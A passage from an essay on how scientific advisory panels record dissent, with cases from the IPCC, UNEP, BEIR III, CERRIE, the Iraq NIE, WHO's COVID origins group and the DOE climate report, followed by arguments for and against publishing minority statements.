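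The evidence that line-by-line approval dilutes summaries is easier to check than the evidence that it commits governments to the findings, because anyone can compare two drafts, while the case for commitment rests largely on what participants say. Commitment could still justify losing some text if it prevents governments from arguing about the basic science whenever they negotiate. Approval looks hardest to justify when a sponsor needs exactly the information that a powerful government wants to remove.

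### The summary that governments failed to approve

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has a similar procedure for its Global Environment Outlook, a large assessment published every five or six years. In late October 2025, delegates met in Nairobi for five days but failed to approve the summary of the seventh edition. UNEP said this had never happened before.

AFP, which saw the minutes of the meeting, reported that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels (Taipei Times, 2025). Other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. As the talks closed, the EU, the UK and several other countries complained of "diversion attempts" without naming anyone. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, defended the right to dissent and said the United States had been quiet until the very end. A participant quoted in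 e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* said the United States had stayed away and then joined by teleconference to reject most of the report.

According to AFP, UN rules allow governments to approve this summary only by consensus. Recording objections in footnotes, under a rule like the IPCC's, might have helped if one country had objected to one paragraph, but there were objections on so many subjects that the footnotes would have had to cover much of the document.

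UNEP published the full report anyway, at about 1,240 pages, on 9 December 2025, during a meeting of its governing body, the UN Environment Assembly. The SDG Knowledge Hub lists an executive summary and a set of key messages released with it. Governments had not negotiated or approved the summary, but at least one circulated it, since a Dutch government website has a copy of UNEP's *Executive Summary of Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025).

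According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), delegates to the Assembly could not agree how their decisions should reflect the report. They left it out of their decision on UNEP's medium-term strategy, although the ministers' declaration welcomed its launch. Defenders of approval could blame this on the lack of an agreed summary. But the governments that blocked the summary already disliked the findings, and they might have resisted any mention of the report even if they had approved a weaker text.

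### From wording to timing

A deadlock over dates has kept the IPCC from reaching the approval sessions for its seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation after the global stocktake, which ends in late 2028. Supporters of the slower schedule argue that the faster one would leave authors too little time and politicise the science by tying it to the stocktake. Whatever a government's motives, a volume published after the stocktake can't inform it, so delay could limit the volume's influence more than any edit to its summary.

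If the schedule counts as a procedural matter, governments could stop seeking consensus and turn to the World Meteorological Organization's regulations. They have instead kept looking for a schedule that everyone will accept. In April 2026, Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said that the volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. Carbon Brief reported that governments will next discuss the dates in Singapore in March, so they will miss that deadline. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's assurance that its work could continue was optimistic, even "misleading", because the conditions would be very difficult.

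## How dissent is recorded: minority statements, footnotes and withdrawn names

Panel members who disagree with a finding usually start by asking for different wording. If they succeed, nobody outside the panel can tell, because a reader who sees "possible" doesn't know that most of the authors preferred "likely". If the panel can't agree on wording, it may add a sentence saying that some experts take another view. Readers then know about the disagreement, but seldom who is on each side. A footnote can name the dissenter. Governments at the IPCC dislike this so much that Saudi Arabia once dropped an objection to avoid it.

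A signed minority statement can give dissenters' reasons as well as their names. Dissenters who can't get one into the report, or won't accept the conditions for including it, can publish a separate report. They can also ask the panel to take their names off the main report, or resign, which journalists are likely to notice.

| Form of dissent | Do readers learn who disagreed? | Do they learn why? |
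|---|---|---|
| Reworded text | No | No |
| Sentence noting other views | Seldom | Sometimes, in outline |
| Footnote | Often | Briefly, if at all |
| Signed minority statement | Yes | Yes |
| Separate report | Yes | Yes, if they find it |
| Withdrawn name | Yes, if they know who was on the panel | Only if the member explains |
| Resignation | Usually | Only if the member explains |

The most visible forms of dissent are not the most informative. A resignation can be widely reported without anyone learning which finding the member rejected. A minority statement in an appendix may explain the whole dispute, but few people read it.

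### The Academies' rule and the NIH record

The National Academies treat a minority statement as a last resort. In their mid-2000s guidelines for reviewers, they ask committees to deal with disagreements "forthrightly" in the report itself. A member who is still dissatisfied may write a dissent of up to 5,000 words. It goes in an appendix, and the committee must mention it in the introductory text and the table of contents. Outside reviewers can comment on the dissent, but its author doesn't have to answer them in writing, unlike the committee, which must do so for the rest of the report.

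The dissenter must also describe the majority's views accurately and keep to the questions in the study's statement of task. The chair of the Academies' review committee handles any questions about whether material is appropriate. The restriction to the statement of task could matter a good deal for tail risks, because a sponsor who keeps an extreme outcome out of that statement also keeps it, at least formally, out of any dissent.

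Panellists at NIH consensus conferences were allowed to write minority reports but hardly ever did. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) counts three in more than 160 conferences, or under 2%. In a 1998 talk, a former director of the office that ran the conferences compared the arrangement to the US Supreme Court's practice of publishing dissents alongside majority opinions. But most of the Court's opinions are now divided, so the same formal right to dissent can be used at very different rates.

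The NIH figure is hard to interpret. The tight timetable may have led some panellists not to record their doubts, but people who have the right to dissent sometimes don't need it. Dang describes the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions. The group deliberately included supporters and critics of the theory and promised to publish any substantial dissent with the results. Nobody wrote a dissent, because the disagreements were small enough to describe in the paper. To tell whether the NIH panels were similar, one would have to know how many panellists wanted to dissent but decided against it.

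### Low-dose radiation, 1980

In 1976 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess how much harm low doses of radiation do. Scientists had fairly good data on high doses, especially from survivors of the atomic bombs, but very little on the low doses that most people receive. The Academy's committee, known as BEIR III, therefore had to extend a curve from the high doses down to the low ones. Its report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), acknowledged that its estimates depended more on the assumed shape of this curve than on the data.

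The committee considered three shapes, where D is the dose and a and b are constants:

- **Linear:** extra cancer risk = aD. Halving the dose halves the risk. This is what one would expect if a single random injury to a cell can start a cancer.
- **Quadratic:** extra cancer risk = bD². Halving the dose cuts the risk to a quarter. This fits the idea that two separate injuries have to combine, which rarely happens when the dose is small.
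- **Linear-quadratic:** extra cancer risk = aD + bD². The curve is nearly straight at low doses and bends upwards at higher ones.

The choice of curve makes little difference at doses where there are data, but a great deal at lower doses. A rad is an old unit of absorbed dose, and natural background radiation was about a tenth of a rad a year. Suppose all three curves give 100 extra cancers in some population at 100 rads, and the two terms of the linear-quadratic curve are equal at that dose.

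| Dose | Linear | Linear-quadratic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rads | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 rads | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 1 rad | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The committee's actual linear and quadratic estimates for a single dose of 10 rads were similarly far apart, differing by about a factor of ten.

Edward Radford, an epidemiologist who chaired the committee, favoured the linear curve. In October 1977 the subcommittee on cancer voted to use it for every cancer except leukaemia. Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist, thought the curve greatly exaggerated the danger of X-rays and gamma rays. The two men presented their views at a press conference in May 1979, soon after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. According to Knudson (1980), a reporter for the *Baltimore Sun*, Radford publicly challenged Rossi to a debate while Philip Handler, the Academy's president, listened "aghast".

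Handler stopped distributing the report. He told Knudson that by that August, what people had called the minority view was "really the majority view, if you count noses". Seven committee members rewrote the cancer sections, and Handler deliberately left Radford and Rossi out of the group. The new version used the linear-quadratic curve wherever possible and, according to Knudson, halved the earlier estimates of cancer deaths.

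Those involved explained this choice differently. Albert Hilberg, the committee's staff scientist, recalled that the members rewriting the report could not choose between the linear and quadratic models and took the combination as a middle ground. Handler wrote to the EPA that many committee members thought it fitted the data best. Both could be true, but the compromise Hilberg described resembles what Handler had rejected when he told Knudson that admitting a range was better than "splitting it down the middle, because that's a lie".

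The published report gave the range of estimates from all three curves, with the linear one as an upper limit for most cancers and the quadratic one as a lower limit. It also included dissenting statements by Radford and Rossi, which the Academy printed exactly as written, with a notice that it had not reviewed them and did not endorse them. Radford's statement took up 28 pages with its references and would have been far too long under the later rule.

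Radford objected partly to the procedure. The full subcommittee had last met in December 1978 and had never reversed its vote. Members received the later changes by post, and few replied. On the science, Radford argued that studies of very different groups of people gave similar risks per rad if one assumed a straight-line relation between dose and risk. The new version had used leukaemia data to set the shape of the curve for all cancers, although leukaemia develops differently from solid tumours.

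Rossi welcomed the new curve but thought the estimates for X-rays and gamma rays were still too high. He could see no excess of cancer deaths below about 300 rads in the Nagasaki data. He warned that regulators would probably choose the highest figure in the report out of caution. But he also thought the committee might have underestimated the danger of neutrons, so he was not simply arguing that radiation was safe.

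Radford and Rossi each made claims that a reviewer could have tested. Radford complained that Rossi's graph of the Japanese deaths did not correct for age, while Rossi assumed that the correction would make little difference. A third member, Edward Webster, added comments that were explicitly not a dissent, and two colleagues endorsed them. Webster accepted the linear-quadratic curve but thought that one set of high estimates, which Radford considered the best available, could not be taken seriously given the Japanese data.

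In his letter, Handler advised the EPA that it could use the linear estimates if it wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic estimates if it wanted the scientists' best judgement. William Mills, an EPA official, told Knudson that the agency would need about six months to review the report and would probably use both curves, for different types of radiation. Mills regretted the delay and did not expect most scientists to accept the result. Handler defended the delay as necessary to avoid "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

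The Academies' next general report on low-dose radiation, published in 1990, returned to the linear model and roughly tripled the estimated risk of solid tumours, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996). The 1990 committee had another decade of data, so its higher estimate doesn't prove that Radford had read the 1980 evidence correctly. But anyone who had read his dissent would have known why a higher estimate was a serious possibility.

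### Radiation inside the body, 2004

In 2001 the British government set up the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) and included opposing sides of a radiation dispute from the start. CERRIE had to judge whether the usual methods underestimate the harm from radioactive material that people swallow or inhale. According to Nuclear Monitor (2004), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the committee's members included both nuclear industry representatives and critics of the industry. Two of the critics were Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign and Chris Busby of Green Audit.

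The arrangement had broken down by the summer of 2004. Hansard (2004), the official record of the UK parliament, includes a July question about e-mails in which members had criticised the committee's work before it was complete. In September, Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman (2004) set out their case separately in *CERRIE Minority Report 2004*. Michael Meacher, who had set up CERRIE when he was environment minister, wrote in the foreword that he was "deeply disappointed" that a minority report was necessary. The main report followed on 20 October.

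Accounts differ on why there were two documents. In the Low Level Radiation Campaign's *Minority Report of CERRIE*, the dissenters blame "last minute intimidation by Government lawyers" for keeping their views out of the final report. The campaign was a party to the dispute, so one would want to see the legal advice before accepting this claim. An Irish minister gave a milder version to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, saying that two people had stepped down from the committee and prepared a minority report (Oireachtas, 2004).

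Resilience's *Nuclear plant radiation may be 10 times previous estimates* (2004) describes the main report as finding that the hazard could be up to ten times greater than earlier estimates. The dissenters thought it was at least 100 times greater and possibly 1,000. COMARE (2004), the standing advisory committee on radiation and health that CERRIE worked under, observed that when experts don't agree "it helps if the size of any discrepancies can be quantified". This discrepancy could be roughly quantified, but a reader who had only the main report could have taken "up to ten times" for the most alarming view on CERRIE.

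Officials mostly responded to the main report. COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004) addressed each of its conclusions and recommendations, and a government answer in Hansard confirms that COMARE endorsed the conclusions on the day they came out. The Irish minister, however, asked his country's radiation protection institute to examine the minority report as well. Britain's Health Protection Agency later dismissed claims that experts had grossly underestimated these risks. It attributed the claims to selective use of data and noted that CERRIE had already addressed most of them.

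Campaigners used both the majority and minority reports, which Nuclear Monitor cited together as criticism of international safety standards. By publishing first, the dissenters also gave opponents something to attack besides their evidence. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, wrote of the committee's "troublesome membership" and found it amazing that Bramhall and Busby had cited their membership in a letter published before the final report.

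A separate report lets dissenters write as much as they like without the majority's permission. But readers of the main report may not see their argument, and officials can more easily treat them as outsiders. The HPA called people who made such claims "minority groups and individuals", although two of them had sat on the government's own committee.

### Iraq's nuclear program, 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. Dissent comes from agencies rather than individuals and can be printed in the text. In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of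 the committee's later report. They finished the estimate by the beginning of October.

One dispute was over a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes, which were central to the argument that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The CIA and most other agencies believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) believed they were for conventional weapons, most likely artillery rockets in INR's view. The classified estimate gave INR's alternative view in a box at the end of its key judgements, where a busy reader had a fair chance of seeing it.

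The National Journal (2006) reported that President Bush received an even shorter version in early October 2002, a one-page summary that mentioned that the Energy Department and INR dissented on the tubes. This suggests that one page is enough room to record a dissent if the writers want to include it.

The public version was much less open about dissent. On 4 October, a week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified "white paper" of 28 pages, compared with 90 for the estimate, according to NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. In 2004 the Senate committee compared the two documents and found that the white paper left out important dissents and overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's alleged stockpiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee concluded that removing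 the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, also found "striking differences" between the white paper and the declassified parts of the estimate.

The CIA could have told readers that agencies disagreed without revealing secrets, so secrecy could explain some cuts but not the failure to mention disagreement. The dissents may instead be missing because the CIA started from a text intended to make a case. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* points to a draft of the white paper from July 2002, before Congress had insisted on an estimate. The CIA could still have added the dissents before it released the paper, since the estimate was complete by then.

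The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) had also doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that some later documents omitted this disagreement, including a CIA analysis of the weapons declaration that Iraq made in December 2002. In public, administration officials cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons program and played down the disagreement about the tubes. After the invasion, US investigators found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program.

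Members of Congress had access to the classified estimate and could have learned of the dispute before they voted, but the public could not. Publishing a dissent in the full report does little for people who see only a summary, unless whoever writes the summary must include the dissent. The Academies' rule requires a mention in the introduction and contents, but the guidelines do not specifically address whether the summary should mention a dissent.

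### The origins of COVID-19, 2025

In November 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), with 27 scientists as members. One of its tasks was to assess how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected people. The main possibilities were that it spread naturally from animals and that it escaped in a laboratory accident or during field research.

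The group published its findings in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (June 2025). The group considered an animal origin "the best supported hypothesis by the available scientific data", but did not reach a firm conclusion. China had not provided the staff health records and laboratory safety documents that WHO had requested, so the group could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. It found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural changes.

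The report lists 23 authors. According to a footnote, three other members asked WHO not to name them as authors: Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Sowath Ly of Cambodia. Carlos Morel of Brazil made the same request and resigned on 13 June, two weeks before publication. The footnote doesn't record what any of them objected to.

Officials were fairly open about the disagreement. Marietjie Venter, the group's chair, said the members had not reached consensus, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025). Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, acknowledged the resignation and the missing names at a press briefing, as CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported. He added that disagreement was "to be expected", according to Global News. But WHO's news release (2025) described the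 report as the work of a panel of 27 experts and thanked them all, so someone who read only the release could have assumed that all 27 endorsed the report.

Journalists reported the names and nationalities because they had little else to report. IPS's *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) described widespread criticism, much of it about the lack of new findings. In 2026, 23 of the original 27 members restated their conclusions in Nature's *COVID’s origins*, again saying that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin.

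The members' nationalities are not enough to establish their missing reasons. The Chinese government had refused to hand over data that the group wanted, and a scientist at a Chinese state institute might find it hard to sign a report criticizing this. But a member might also withdraw because the group had given too much weight to a laboratory accident, or too little, and these objections would lead a reader to adjust the group's conclusions in opposite directions. In 1980 a reader could see that Radford thought the radiation estimates too low and Rossi thought most of them too high, whereas the WHO footnote identifies four dissenters without indicating which way they disagreed.

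## Arguments for and against publishing minority statements

Dang, a philosopher of science, and Pamuk (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, both want expert panels to publish a minority statement beside the main report when members cannot settle a disagreement. Both take the US Supreme Court as a model. Together with John Beatty's work on how panels mask disagreement, their papers make a case with three premises:

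1. Members who agree on a conclusion may have different or even conflicting reasons for it, and the agreed text can hide them.
2. Readers need those reasons to decide what to do.
3. A majority that expects a published dissent will write a more careful report.

### What an agreed text hides

Suppose two advisers both oppose approving a drug. One thinks the trials failed to show that it works, while the other thinks it works but harms the liver. If a new trial clearly shows that the drug works, only the first adviser has reason to reconsider. A minister who sees only their joint advice can't tell whether the new trial matters. Beatty's main example is a group of American geneticists who agreed on a maximum radiation dose in the 1950s but disagreed about how to calculate one.

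This premise supports publishing more than dissents. Supreme Court justices who accept a ruling for different legal reasons can write concurring opinions, and either drug adviser might want to write one. A panel that publishes only its dissents still hides any conflict among the majority's reasons. Publishing a record of votes, as the political theorist Alfred Moore has proposed, would hide even more. Pamuk points out that readers learn little from a tally about why members disagreed or how reasonable the disagreement was.

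Pamuk argues that readers need the reasons because advisers have to simplify. To decide what to leave out, advisers must judge what matters, and their readers may judge differently. The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can largely avoid such judgements by weakening their wording until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. Pamuk objects that this can remove weakly supported possibilities that would matter enormously to someone with a lot to lose. For example, health officials may treat a very rare vaccine injury as negligible and not mention it. Parents who fear that injury may start to distrust the officials when they hear about it elsewhere.

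Pamuk also cites the advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In February and March 2020, senior US health officials all told the public not to buy masks, without mentioning that scientists disagreed about them. They reversed this advice in April, but many people did not follow the new guidance. Pamuk thinks the reversal would have gone better if the officials had presented the best case for masks from the start. That seems plausible, but President Trump was also insisting that masks were voluntary, so it is hard to know how much difference this would have made.

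### Whether the prospect of dissent makes reports better

Pamuk calls the possibility of a published dissent "a disciplining force" on the majority. The dissenters have sat through the meetings and know which assumptions are weakest, so the majority has a reason to support its claims properly and not to overstate or understate the uncertainty. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg described a similar effect at the Supreme Court. In her experience, a good dissent led the justice writing for the majority to refine and clarify the first draft.

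In 1976, US government advisers unanimously backed vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Several of them later admitted that they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but policymakers hadn't heard this at the time. Pamuk thinks the greatest damage may have been to public trust in vaccination. The doubters might still have recommended the program, since even a small chance of a deadly pandemic can justify a large precaution. But President Ford would have learned from a written dissent that some of his advisers thought a pandemic unlikely.

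There is little direct evidence that published dissents discipline panels, partly because panels rarely publish them. Pamuk found no expert committee that issued a written dissent during the COVID-19 pandemic. The closest case was Independent SAGE, a rival to SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group. Independent SAGE streamed some of its meetings on YouTube and published all its advice. According to Pamuk, this pressure led SAGE to share more of its evidence. But these critics worked outside the official panel, so the example is better evidence for public criticism in general than for minority statements.

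The prospect of a dissent could also weaken a report, if the majority adds caveats to stop a colleague from writing one. But a panel that can publish dissents has less need for everyone to agree. In the imaginary panel of five whose estimates ran from 1% to 40%, if the member at 1% can dissent, the other four can write "at least 5%" instead of "at least 1%", and readers see both figures. The member at 40% can also dissent, so readers see the highest estimate too.

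### Experiments with dissenters in a group

Psychologists have tested whether dissent improves a group's thinking while it is still discussing a question. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared groups that had a genuine dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. The groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the position they were arguing for. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

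These results suggest that a chair can't replace a missing viewpoint by asking someone to argue for it. Members may treat the exercise as a formality and feel they have considered the other side.

Dissent can also help a group use what its members already know. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths, but each person knows about a different two. Candidate B has three strengths, and everyone knows about all three. Each person therefore prefers B, although they would all prefer A if they pooled their information. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

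In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a problem of this kind, with four candidates to choose from. When all three members started with the same wrong favourite, the group hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups did better when members started with different favourites, even if every favourite was wrong, and better still when one member already preferred the right candidate. Groups whose members disagreed had more intense and less one-sided discussions.

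Specialists on an assessment panel also know different things, so these experiments give sponsors a good reason to appoint people who disagree. They provide much weaker support for publishing the disagreement afterwards, because a panel could benefit from its dissenters during discussion and still publish a unanimous text. Allowing published dissents could improve the discussion further if it made members speak more freely or the majority listen more carefully, but neither team tested this.

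### Cohesion, fringe views and capture

Dang thinks people exaggerate the danger that minority statements will split a panel. Without such statements, a member who rejects the majority's view may have to withdraw their name or resign, as happened in WHO's group on the origins of COVID-19. The organisers of the Many Smiles Collaboration reported that a plan for dissents reassured members that they would get credit for their work even if they couldn't agree. But nobody in that collaboration used the plan, so it's unclear how well the group would have coped with a serious dispute. CERRIE, the British committee on internal radiation, included opponents from the start and still ended with two rival reports.

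Sponsors may dislike a divided panel more than its members do. Stern's *Review of Politics and Expertise* (2022) describes a French committee that had to choose between two tunnel projects for the Saint-Quentin Canal at the start of the nineteenth century. Its members decided they were not qualified to make the final choice and issued conflicting majority and minority opinions, which enraged Napoleon. Pamuk would count this case in favour of dissents, because they force leaders to take responsibility for a choice they might prefer to attribute to the experts. Moore and MacKenzie's *Policymaking During Crises* similarly argues that open disagreement among diverse advisers makes it harder for politicians to pass off political judgements as expert advice.

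Even someone who accepts these arguments might want a single answer in an emergency. Pamuk replies that experts in a new crisis have poor evidence and little time to check it, so any consensus is more likely to reflect a wish to look united. This is a good reason to distrust a hasty consensus, but it doesn't show that officials can always wait for a debate. However, a dissenter could write a one-page statement in an afternoon.

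The right to dissent also gives a platform to people with bad arguments. Dang replies that a panel whose members respond to reasons and care about the truth will rarely produce fringe dissents, and can use discussion to separate legitimate objections from the rest. But this makes the majority the judge of its own critics. Most doctors in the 1970s would probably have considered the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers a fringe view, though it was later accepted.

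Dang takes the danger of capture more seriously. A company that can't win over a whole panel might need only one sympathetic member to get a doubtful statement into an official report, and the history of tobacco shows how useful doubt can be to an industry. Dang wants authors to sign both majority and minority positions so that readers can see who is behind them, but concedes that minority statements may not suit a field that special interests have already captured.

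Signatures may not help ordinary readers much. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Each person read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the critic was an expert in the subject and whether they had a vested interest, such as working for a company that made weight-loss pills.

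In all three samples, people trusted the scientist more when the critic's expertise was in another field. Among the students, this effect was moderate (d = 0.39, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations). A critic's vested interest made a small difference to the students and hardly any to the other two groups. A panel therefore shouldn't assume that readers will discount a dissent because its author has declared an interest, although journalists and officials can still use a disclosure that most readers overlook. The critics in these articles gave no reasons, so people might respond differently to a full minority statement.

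### Effects on public support

An experiment by the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen gives sponsors a reason to worry about publishing dissent. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), they surveyed 1,000 Americans and told some of them that scientists agreed to varying degrees about an environmental problem. Hearing about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume nearly all scientists agree unless they hear otherwise.

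If that's right, even an accurate report of strong but incomplete agreement can lower support. But a panel that hides a legitimate dissent for this reason is deciding for the public which policy deserves support. The result also may not apply to dissents about extreme outcomes. The experiment concerned sceptics who doubted the problem, whereas a dissenter who thinks the majority has underestimated a danger might increase support for action.

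Pamuk replies that people do not lose trust in scientific findings when researchers report uncertainty, especially when they express it in numbers. This reply is weaker than it looks, because disclosing disagreement is different from disclosing uncertainty. Readers may think a united panel is being careful when it estimates "between 2 and 4 metres", but may suspect that someone is incompetent when one expert estimates 2 metres and another estimates 4.

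Later experiments mostly tested the reverse, by telling people how strongly scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a study of 10,527 people, found that describing the consensus that humans are causing climate change substantially corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree (d = 0.47) but only slightly increased their own belief in climate change. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, Kahan's reanalysis of an earlier study of consensus messages, found that their effect on support for cutting emissions was trivial and not statistically significant. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, a survey experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, found that political identity, and especially the politicisation of science, can limit the effect of such messages.

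If hearing about agreement changes people's policy views so little, hearing about a minority statement might not change them much either. But this is only an inference, since news of disagreement could have a larger effect than news of agreement. What people believed beforehand also matters. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed 3,367 people for *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* and found that educated non-experts thought there was more disagreement in climate science than climate experts did. This is evidence against the idea that everyone assumes near-unanimity, at least for climate change.

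None of these researchers gave people the same panel report with and without a signed minority statement. Aklin and Urpelainen's result is therefore a reason to explain a dissent carefully, including how many members hold it and how the majority answers it, but not a strong enough reason to leave the dissent out.

### Five authors chosen by the energy secretary

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report signed by its five authors, who reject much of the scientific consensus on climate change. The report met Dang's demand for signatures, but critics saw it as an example of the capture Dang fears.

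John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer formed what the U.S. Department of Energy called the Climate Working Group. Energy secretary Chris Wright chose all five, according to the foreword to the group's report, as described in Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science*. Wright assembled them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

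The Department of Energy (2025) presented the report as a critical assessment of "the conventional narrative on climate change" and invited public comments. The five authors concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good. According to the Department of Energy's *Climate* page, they also expected US policy to have direct effects on the global climate that are too small to detect.

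The EPA was then proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare (the "endangerment finding"), which underlies much of US climate regulation. The proposal cited the working group's report 22 times, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*.

More than 85 scientists and other experts responded with a 459-page document in which they called the report biased, full of errors and unfit for guiding policy. The National Academies also assessed the evidence in *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025). Their committee concluded that the science linking emissions to public harm had become stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*.

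The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires committees advising the government to hold open meetings, keep public records and have a fairly balanced membership. The Energy Department argued that the law didn't apply because the group had met only to exchange facts or information with an official. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025), he found that the authors had given policy advice, and that receiving one round of comments on a draft was not such an exchange.

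In December the government stopped contesting that it had broken the law, although its lawyer told the judge there were "really no concessions" to present, E&E News reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. According to records the judge ordered the government to release, the group had met in secret at least 18 times. On 30 January 2026, Young entered judgment that the law had applied to the group all along. Young observed that the department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints, Friedman reported in the *New York Times*.

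Young ruled on how the department had set up and run the panel, not on whether its report was right about the climate. The department noted that he had also refused to make it withdraw or stop using the report. A department spokesman accused the critics of trying to silence scientists who had "merely pointed out" that climate science is far from settled.

The EPA finalized the repeal in early 2026 but stated in a footnote that, because of concerns from some commenters, it would not rely on the working group or its report. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the agency based the repeal on its reading of the law and did not use or evaluate the science to justify it. The way Wright chose the authors may have made their report a legal liability for the policy it was meant to support.

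A dissent from a balanced panel gives readers information that they can't get from a group chosen for its views. Suppose 3% of the experts on some question hold a certain view. A panel of 15 experts picked at random has about a 37% chance of including at least one of them. If that person still disagrees after hearing the other members' arguments, readers learn that the view withstood a serious challenge and that it had little support on the panel. The chance that five experts picked at random would all hold the view is about 1 in 41 million. But a sponsor who searches among 1,000 experts will find about 30 who do, and can easily fill a five-member panel. Readers can't infer from that panel's unanimity how common the view is.

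The way the five authors were selected doesn't prove that they were wrong, and critics still had to examine their arguments. On a balanced panel, colleagues would have done some of this before publication. A defender of Wright could say that ordinary climate panels exclude people like Curry and Koonin, so they needed a panel of their own. If so, the administration could have put two of them on the National Climate Assessment instead of dismissing its authors. They could then have written a minority statement for readers to compare with the majority's report.

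### Tests for admitting a dissent

These cases suggest that a panel should publish a minority statement only if its author says which finding they reject, what evidence they rely on and what they would conclude instead, with a number if the majority gives one. Readers can then tell whether the dissenter thinks a risk is higher or lower, which they could not tell from WHO's footnote about its missing authors.

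A dissenting author should also have expertise in the disputed finding. An expert on ice sheets may be qualified to dissent on sea level but not on the economics of sea walls. Readers in van Antwerpen and colleagues' experiments noticed this kind of difference, so panels have another reason to describe a dissenter's expertise accurately.

Outside reviewers should examine a minority statement, and the dissenter should have to answer them in writing, as the majority does. The National Academies' rule seems too lenient because it does not require the dissenter to reply. The Energy Department had federal employees review its draft, but the government disclosed their names only after a court ordered it to in January 2026.

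Dissenters should disclose who pays them and how they came to be on the panel. Because many readers ignore vested interests, whoever oversees the review should check these disclosures and ask for corrections if an interest seems to have distorted the argument. The majority should follow the same rule. The National Academies' 2025 climate report, for example, discloses its committee's unavoidable conflicts of interest in an appendix.

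Someone outside the majority should apply these tests, without judging whether the dissent is likely to be right. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren could have passed all four in the early 1980s with their theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Warren, a pathologist, had seen the bacteria in stomach samples, and Marshall, a trainee physician, treated patients with stomach complaints. But they would probably have lost a vote among leading specialists.

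## The argument that consensus understates extreme outcomes

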